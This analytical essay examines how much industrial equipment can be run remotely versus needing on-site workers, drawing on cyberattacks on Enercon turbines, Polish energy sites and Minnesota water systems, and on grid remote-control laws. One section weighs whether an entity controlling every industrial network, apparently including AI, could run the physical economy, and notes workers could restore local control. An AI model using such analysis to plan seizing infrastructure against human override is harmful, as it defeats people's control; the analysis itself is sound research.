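Equinor, the Norwegian energy company, designed its Oseberg H platform to need only one or two maintenance visits a year, or one every 4,400 to 8,800 hours. That was a design target, and the platform has little besides wells and valves. Older unattended platforms with more equipment may need a crew every few weeks. No factory seems to have published an average interval between visits. Fanuc's robots could reportedly run unsupervised for up to 30 days (720 hours), so the average was presumably shorter.

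These intervals aren't directly comparable, because a crew may spend several days on a platform and do dozens of jobs, while a technician may visit a turbine to change one sensor. Hours of on-site labour per unit of output would be a fairer measure. By that measure, even a mine with driverless trucks depends heavily on people on site, since hundreds may still work there. The intervals also come from equipment that technicians maintain. If maintenance stopped, small faults they would normally catch would grow into large ones, and the intervals would shorten.

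### Jobs that people can do from home

Economists have studied the related question of how much work people can do without being in a particular place. The best-known answer comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, which Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman wrote at the start of the 2020 pandemic. They estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46% of all wages.

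Dingel and Neiman started with nearly 1,000 occupations in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. As the research group Epoch AI explains, O*NET doesn't directly record which jobs people can do at home, so Dingel and Neiman looked for signs that a job couldn't be done there. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, its average worker used email less than once a month or most of its workers were outdoors every day. The share of jobs that passed was 8% in farming, 19% in transport and warehousing, and 22% in manufacturing, compared with 83% in education.

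Epoch AI later had a language model, GPT-4o, classify the tasks in each occupation. Epoch found that people could do about 34% of tasks remotely, but that only 13% of occupations had five most important tasks that could all be done remotely. Counting only the top three tasks raised the share to 18%, about half of Dingel and Neiman's 37%. Epoch explains the gap by saying that people accepted lower standards during the pandemic, when a video call with a doctor was often better than nothing. The language model may also have made mistakes, since Epoch checked only a small sample of its answers by hand. Surveys of what people actually do show that Americans have worked roughly a quarter of their paid days from home since 2023.

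None of these figures measures how much machinery can be operated remotely. An accountant at a car factory can work from home even if every robot in the building is offline. A hydropower station with no staff adds no jobs to the count, but operators can start and stop it from another town. Dingel and Neiman classed 37% of jobs in utilities as possible to do from home, although operators in rich countries can probably open nearly every high-voltage breaker from a control room.

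Their method even tends to exclude remote operators, because it rules out any occupation in which controlling machines and processes is very important. They reasonably assumed that the worker has to be near the machine. So someone in Perth who directs driverless trucks more than 1,000 km away could count as unable to work remotely.

Job-based figures are more useful for estimating how much an economy needs people on site, but they are imprecise for that too. A job that needs one hour of physical work a month fails Dingel and Neiman's test, just as a bricklayer's job does, and Epoch's 34% is a share of tasks, not of working hours.

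### Turbines and solar farms that lost contact

A communications failure shows how much equipment needs its remote operators from hour to hour. On 24 February 2022, a cyberattack on a satellite network cut the link between the German turbine maker Enercon and 5,800 of its wind turbines in central Europe. The turbines had a total capacity of more than 10 GW, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Enercon could no longer monitor or operate them remotely, but they kept generating in automatic mode.

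When Enercon, the turbines' maker, lost control of all 5,800, grid operators could still curtail them through their own links. The share of turbines that could be curtailed remotely therefore hardly changed. Power Technology reported that the German cybersecurity agency expected no effect on the grid's stability for the same reason.

Enercon's technicians reconnected the turbines by replacing satellite modems or switching wind farms to the mobile phone network. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that on 22 March, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off. By 19 April, 1,217 were back, so reconnecting about 94% of the farms took 54 days.

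People still looked after the turbines during those weeks. Enercon asked owners to report faults directly because its software could no longer detect them, and service crews kept working. If each turbine normally needed four visits a year, the 5,800 turbines would have needed about 1,650 visits in the first 26 days. Nobody seems to have published how much output the turbines lost because faults went unnoticed or control rooms couldn't restart them.

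Something similar happened in Poland on 29 December 2025, when attackers disabled communications equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer incident response team, says that the local network companies lost remote control of the sites but that production continued. The continued supply was welcome because the weather was cold and snowy. On a sunny day with too much power, the same failure would have been a bigger problem, because the companies couldn't have cut the farms' output remotely.

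Less is known about the recovery in Poland than about Enercon's. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* reports that the attacks permanently damaged some equipment, so workers presumably had to replace it on site. There appears to be no public account of how long that took.

In the same month, attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish plant that produces electricity and heat for 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) credits the operators' quick response with keeping the outage short, and the heating never failed. Unlike wind and solar farms, which can run unattended for weeks, a steam turbine usually needs people to restart it after it stops.

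### Minnesota's water utilities

The attacks on Minnesota water systems, which led security companies to count exposed controllers, tested local override more directly. They hit more than 30 community systems on 26 and 27 July 2026, according to *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* (Vicens, 2026). The state counted every system where investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not water service suffered, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026).

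Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, had the worst publicly known outage. The attackers stopped its well and treatment plant, leaving residents with only the water already in the tower. An operator noticed on Monday morning, and the city asked people to use less water. Staff restored operations in less than two hours, according to Security Today's *Minnesota Water Facilities Shift to Manual Operations Following Cyberattacks* (2026). Carlson (2026), in *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems*, says the water was back by Monday night. The accounts may describe different steps, such as restarting the plant and refilling the tower.

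Braham's administrator told Carlson that somebody has to be inside the plant to alter the chemical doses, so the attackers could stop the well remotely but couldn't change the chemical feed. Afterwards the city disconnected the whole plant from the internet to protect the rest of it in the same way. On 4 August, staff were still running the plant by hand, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

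Braham's public works department has two people. If each works 40 hours a week and their shifts never overlap, they can cover 80 of the week's 168 hours. Nobody is there to change a setting at the plant during the other 88 hours, so the plant still depends on automatic controls, even though the city describes its operation as manual.

Plymouth, which has about 80,000 residents, lost contact with two water towers and 14 lift stations, which raise sewage so that it can flow downhill again. CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) reports that the city disconnected its systems from outside networks and switched to full manual operation. Crews drove to the sites to check that they were working. Water levels and quality didn't change, and crews reconnected all the affected equipment a day and a half after the trouble began, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water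 facilities* (2026). Plymouth's public works director said that if nobody had noticed the problem and the lift stations had stopped pumping, sewage could have backed up into basements.

Other places did worse. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes reports from water utilities in at least seven states, including flooding and loss of pressure. The damage depended partly on whether the utility could switch to manual operation, which the agencies advise utilities to practise. Minnesota hasn't named most of the systems involved, so Braham and Plymouth may not be typical.

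### What local override can and can't do

In Braham, the remote stop command worked fully until somebody got to the plant and undid it. The share of a sector that can be stopped remotely is therefore a poor guide to how long it would stay stopped. The stoppage may last a couple of hours if the equipment is undamaged and staff live nearby, but it could last days on an offshore platform in a storm, or at a plant where the command damaged the machinery.

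Manual override also becomes harder as the number of sites grows. Suppose a city's 14 lift stations have stopped pumping automatically, each can hold two hours of sewage, and a crew needs 20 minutes to drive to one and pump it out. One crew would take 4 hours 40 minutes to visit them all, so the city would need three crews working day and night. A utility with 140 stations would need about 24. Few utilities employ that many people, because remote control allowed them to manage with fewer.

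People standing next to a machine can't always control it. The soldiers who took the harvesters from Melitopol couldn't start them, and the American owners of the blocked Deye inverters had to contact their dealers. Anyone on site can operate a pump with a switch on its panel, but an inverter or harvester may run only if its maker's software allows it, so a town could have people beside every machine and still be unable to run them.

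Enercon's wind turbines barely needed their remote operators because automatic controls could handle normal running, while Minnesota's water utilities had people who could take over. Equipment with neither such controls nor people to take over would stop soon after losing its remote link, as driverless mining trucks do by design.

### Does on-site labour limit what network control can achieve?

Someone who controlled every industrial network in a country but had no people of their own on site could stop a great deal of equipment, but would find it much harder to keep it running. Some machines would begin to fail within days, and local staff could take back control of many others by turning a switch. This strengthens Timothy B. Lee's argument that a person still has to be there for the last 1% of the work, because that work includes the repairs that everything else depends on.

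A calculation by Epoch AI shows how tight the limit could be, although Epoch itself doubts that it is tight. Suppose AI systems could do unlimited amounts of the 34% of work that people can do remotely, and half the people they replaced moved to physical jobs. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use one kind of work in place of another. In Epoch's pessimistic case the elasticity is 0.5, so remote work is a poor replacement for physical work. The supply of physical labour then sets the ceiling:

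physical workers = (0.66 + 0.17) / 0.66 = 1.26 times today's number

maximum output = 1.26 / 0.66 = 1.9 times today's

Even unlimited AI would therefore less than double the economy until machines could do physical work. Epoch thinks a much higher elasticity is more likely, in which case output could grow more than tenfold. Its main evidence is that US GDP fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers began working from home. This is weak support, because most of those people kept doing the same tasks from home, while the staff of power stations and warehouses kept going in. The small fall in GDP is therefore little guide to whether remote work could replace the work those staff did on site.

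Forethought expects AI to work around the shortage of robots by directing people first. It estimates that better instructions, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. It expects robots to come later partly because companies have far more data on office work than on physical tasks, and partly because a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once but would need years to build millions of robots. By Forethought's count, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

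Forethought estimates that once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, the stock would at first double in about a year with today's physical technology, and the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. The one-year figure starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half its physical capital and so could in principle reproduce that capital in two years. Forethought then shortens the time because AI would improve productivity. But much of American factories' output is food, medicine and other consumer goods, and a biscuit factory, for example, can't readily switch to making robots.

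Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that tasks machines can't do would hold growth back less than people expect. Binder points out that people have operated machines from a distance since the late 1940s, in radioactive rooms and on the seabed. The machines could do skilled work, but each needed a human operator. An AI able to do any remote job could take the operator's place.

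If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder adds, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. This is right if the workers can move. An accountant can't quickly switch to repairing turbines at sea, and the people with the right skills may live on another continent. But AI could guide an inexperienced worker through many repairs, and retraining is a much smaller obstacle over several years.

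The dispute is partly about timescale. The sceptics are right that, over days or weeks and with existing equipment, nobody could run much of the physical economy from a network alone. Binder accepts that the factories and machines for full automation don't exist yet, and estimates that even electricity generation would take about four years to double. Over a decade, each machine could come to need much less human labour. If a robot needs one hour of repairs for every 20 hours it runs, a technician working a 40-hour week can support 800 robot-hours, which equals the weekly hours of 20 people.

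That calculation assumes the technician turns up. Forethought's first stage depends on human workers even more than today's economy does, since people would still do most of the physical work and only the source of their instructions would change. That dependence would offer little protection if the workers didn't know or didn't mind who was giving the orders. Workers who objected could refuse to make repairs, or go to the panel and turn the switch to "local".

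## Is the remotely operable share growing?

The remotely operable share is probably growing, because much of the equipment owners buy today accepts remote commands and much of what they scrap doesn't. But equipment lasts a long time, and how many people are needed to operate it in ten years will depend partly on how quickly owners replace it. Few of the available figures measure remote control directly.

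### How fast equipment turns over

Suppose 40% of a sector's equipment is remotely operable, everything new is remotely operable, and the average machine lasts 25 years. If owners replace the same fraction of old equipment each year, then:

share after t years = 1 − 0.6 × e^(−t/25)

The 0.6 is the share of the stock that started without remote control, and e^(−t/25) is the fraction of that share still in use after t years. After ten years the remotely operable share is 1 − 0.6e^(−10/25), or about 60%. It started at 40%, so it gains an average of about two percentage points a year, even though every new machine is connected.

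The projected share depends heavily on how long equipment lasts. With an average life of 12 years, which is plausible for a solar inverter, the share reaches 74% after ten years. With an average life of 60 years, which is plausible for a pipeline, it reaches 49%.

The formula also assumes that owners replace equipment at random. If every machine lasted exactly 25 years, ages were evenly spread and the unconnected machines were the oldest, the share would reach 80% after ten years, because everything scrapped would be unconnected. Connected equipment can also be scrapped first, since a valve with a handwheel may outlast several generations of electronics.

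Owners can convert a machine before it wears out. They can put a motor on an old valve, and Roy Hill converted 78 ordinary mining trucks to run without drivers. But connections fail when a modem dies or a customer changes internet provider. The table shows how much these changes affect the remotely operable share, starting from 40% in each case.

| Assumption | Share after ten years |
|---|---|
| All new equipment is remotely operable | 60% |
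| Owners also retrofit 3% of the remaining equipment each year | 70% |
| No retrofits, and 3% of working connections fail each year without repair | 49% |
| Both the retrofits and the failures | 59% |
| No retrofits or failures, but only 60% of new equipment is remotely operable | 47% |

In the third case the share can never pass 57%, because the number of connections that fail each year eventually equals the number that new equipment adds. Repairing connections can therefore matter as much as buying connected machines.

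### Why owners add remote control

Owners save on wages and travel, but the savings often come in steps. Suppose a pumping station needs a worker there all day to do three jobs. Automating two of them saves almost nothing because the worker still has to be there for the third, but automating all three saves the whole wage. A company may therefore leave a site unchanged for years and then convert all of it at once.

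Safety is another reason to operate equipment remotely. Moving a loader's driver out of an underground mine protects the driver from rockfalls, and moving an offshore platform's controls to land spares the operators helicopter flights. The benefit is greatest if nobody has to go back regularly for tasks such as cleaning a sensor.

Cheaper communications make remote control worthwhile at smaller sites. Suppose it costs $300 to send somebody to a well to change a setting. A link that costs $10,000 a year pays for itself only if it replaces 34 visits, but one that costs $1,500 a year needs to replace only five. Satellites in low orbit now provide fast connections in places where cables and mobile networks don't reach. Mines and factories can build private mobile networks, and Germany began reserving radio spectrum for these in 2019. Some owners will use a better link only to collect readings,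 though, because that is cheaper to set up and less dangerous if someone hacks it.

### Laws that require remote control

Electricity is the main sector where governments require new equipment to accept remote commands. The rules mostly cover small generators, because millions of them together can now destabilize the grid if nobody can reduce their output.

| Rule | Equipment | Required command | When it applies |
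|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales backstop | New and upgraded solar systems up to 200 kW | Reduce exports or pause generation | From 23 November 2026, reaching the whole state by early February 2027 |
| EU rules of 2016 | New generators from 0.8 kW | Stop or reduce output | From April 2019 |
| EU draft of 2026, generators and batteries | New equipment from 0.8 kW | Generators reduce output, and batteries change how much they charge or discharge | Two years after the rules enter into force |
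| EU draft of 2026, cars that can feed the grid | New cars and chargers from 0.8 kW | Change how much they charge or discharge | Three years after entry into force for new models, and four for all new cars |

In New South Wales, the installer must use equipment that meets Australia's communications standard and pass a connection test, according to Essential Energy, one of the state's three local network companies. Systems above 200 kW must also accept remote reductions, but the network company and customer choose the technology together, according to the NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism*. For generators on high-voltage lines, Essential Energy's *Emergency backstop requirements for embedded generation using SCADA* calls for a control unit owned by the network company on the customer's premises.

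The scheme doesn't affect the roughly one million rooftop systems that the NSW Government says are already installed in the state, unless their owners upgrade them. Suppose installers fit 100,000 systems a year, half on buildings with no solar and half as replacements or upgrades. After five years, the rules would cover 500,000 of 1.25 million systems, or 40%. If 60% of those responded to a shutdown command, operators could shut down 24% of all systems.

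Delays therefore have lasting effects. The NSW Government first proposed to start in the southern spring of 2025, so the delay exempts roughly another year's worth of new systems until somebody upgrades or replaces them.

The scheme gives owners a good reason to keep their connections working. Connected customers can choose a flexible limit that lets them export up to 5 or 10 kW per phase, but if a system goes offline, its export limit drops to 1.5 kW until the connection returns. This should reduce the unrepaired failures that slow growth in the turnover calculation. However, an installer can pass the connection test with a phone hotspot, so a passed test doesn't always mean a permanent connection.

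European rules don't ensure that the smallest generators can be operated remotely. The regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016) requires these generators to have an input port and to stop producing within five seconds of receiving an instruction through it. But it lets the network company decide whether to require the equipment needed to operate the port remotely. An inverter on a garage roof can therefore comply with nothing plugged into its port. Such an inverter would be easy to retrofit but isn't remotely operable yet.

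The European Commission's *Establishing a network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), the draft replacement, keeps the port and still lets the network company decide whether to require remote control. It extends the rules to batteries and to cars that can feed power back to the grid. Including batteries could matter a lot, because they must be able to adjust both charging and discharging. Most solar rules only help an operator cut output, while a network of controllable batteries could also supply power on command.

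These changes will be slow. According to VDE FNN's *Reinstate established deadlines for the national implementation of the NC RfG 2.0*, the draft is largely based on a proposal ACER made in December 2023, and the public consultation ended on 25 August 2026. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force, so new generators won't have to comply until at least five years after the proposal. Older plants can keep following the 2016 rules until their owners significantly modernise them.

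Germany also has laws for flexible loads such as car chargers and heat pumps. VDE FNN, a German forum that writes technical rules for electricity networks, describes in *Zielbild zur Steuerung in der Niederspannung* how local network companies may temporarily limit the power this equipment draws. Another law requires remote control of nearly all renewable generators except plug-in solar panels below 2 kW.

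These laws are poorly coordinated. One command limits what a home's panels produce, another what the home exports, and a third what its car charger draws. These commands can work against each other, as when a long-distance grid company orders the panels to produce less while the local company, with an overloaded cable, orders the charger to draw less. VDE FNN says confusion over which commands to support is holding back the installation of controls.

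### Advice and laws that limit it

American security agencies advise water utilities and other owners to take their controllers off the public internet. Most owners can do that and keep remote control, but a few disconnect entirely. Braham disconnected its whole water plant after the Minnesota attacks, which reduced the plant's remotely operable share to zero.

Separating a factory's machines from its office network may prevent people off site from controlling them, though operators in the plant's control room can still operate all of them. Some companies install a one-way gateway, a device that lets readings leave the plant but physically prevents any message from coming in. Data collection can then grow while off-site control falls.

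Lithuania's parliament passed a law on 12 November 2024 restricting who may remotely control solar farms, wind farms and batteries above 100 kW, of which the country had more than 1,000 (LRT, *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm*, 2024). The law bars companies from countries that Lithuania considers a security threat, including China, from remotely changing a plant's output or switching it on or off (European Solar Manufacturing Council, *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China*). New plants had to comply from 1 May 2025 and existing ones by 1 May 2026 (pv magazine, *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices*, 2024).

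Lithuania's solar cybersecurity law probably changed the remotely operable share very little. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* notes that companies can still sell and install Chinese equipment, and the law doesn't stop Lithuanian grid operators from curtailing it. If the law works, fewer organisations can control each plant remotely. The law exempts systems smaller than 100 kW, which include most household systems, so their makers can keep whatever access they have.

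The EU has so far restricted funding rather than access. In April 2026 the European Commission barred inverters from "high-risk" suppliers, including every maker headquartered in China, from solar and storage projects that receive EU loans or direct funding. The Commission refused to delay its 1 November 2026 deadline despite warnings from investors and the renewable energy industry, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026).

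Estimates of the ban's effect on solar differ. *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, by Abnett, Twidale and Chestney for Reuters, reports that it could affect more than a fifth of new capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the affected demand at just over 21 GW from 2027 to 2030, according to Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations*. If Europe installs about 60 GW a year, that is about 9% of installations over those four years. The two estimates may cover different projects or measure capacity differently.

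The restriction doesn't affect inverters already on roofs, and a project that can't buy a Chinese inverter will normally buy another make that also accepts remote commands. The main effect should be on how concentrated supply is, since Chinese companies supplied more than 80% of the inverters shipped to Europe in 2025. The restriction could also slow growth slightly in central and eastern Europe, where Wood Mackenzie expects it to cut new solar and storage by at least 5% through 2030.

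Broader restrictions may follow. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* describes a proposal that would let the Commission ban high-risk suppliers' components from important systems and limit remote processing from outside the EU. *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports a recommendation that restrictions cover every part of the solar market, including plug-in panels. DW notes that nobody is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid, so these measures are precautionary.

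European governments therefore want grid operators to be able to command every new inverter, but want some inverter manufacturers to lose that ability.

### Which trends show growth in control?

| Series | Change | What is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous haul trucks worldwide (GlobalData) | Nearly 1,600 in May 2023, 3,832 in July 2025 and 5,684 in July 2026 | Remote control, though the last figure includes trucks that may still have drivers |
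| Key processes under numerical control in China (industry ministry) | 24.6% in 2012, 55.3% in 2021 and 68.6% in 2025 | Automatic control, with or without a network |
| EU enterprises using connected devices (Eurostat) | 29% in 2021, with no comparable earlier figure | Unknown, and the figure mixes control with monitoring |
| Industrial robots worldwide (IFR) | 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier | Automation |
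| Industrial hosts exposed to the internet (Censys) | About 129,000 in 2024 and 134,000 in early 2026 | Very little, and it measures exposure rather than control |

The truck counts are the only series here that clearly shows growth in remote control. If the world had 134,000 mining trucks throughout, the driverless share rose quickly, from 1.2% to 4.2% in just over three years. If a truck lasts 12 years, mines replace about 11,000 a year, and the 1,852 driverless trucks added in the latest year equal about a sixth of that. Unless that fraction rises or mines convert more of their old trucks, the driverless share will level off at around 17%.

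China's numerical-control rate is good evidence that factories are becoming easier to connect. The share not under numerical control has shrunk by about 9% a year since 2021, more than twice as fast as it would if firms only replaced machines at the end of a 25-year life, so Chinese firms are probably upgrading old machines as well as buying new ones. But the rate also counts machines with no network connection, so the remotely operable share may have risen by much less.

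Adding robots probably increases the share of the physical economy that can be stopped remotely more than the share that can be started remotely, because most robots work in factories that still need people. The number of devices exposed to the internet has barely changed, but that count leaves out most equipment on private networks.

Data collection has probably grown faster than remote control in most sectors. Tractors, pumps and electricity meters now routinely send readings, and adding a sensor is usually cheaper than adding a motor.

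Electricity is the most likely exception, because laws in that sector specifically require remote control, and solar farms and batteries are replacing power stations that need a crew to start them. Since January 2026, Germany's annual check has covered plants below 100 kW only if they are remotely controllable. The capacity of these small plants in each year's check could therefore become a direct measure of growth, if network operators publish it separately and report how much of it responds to commands.
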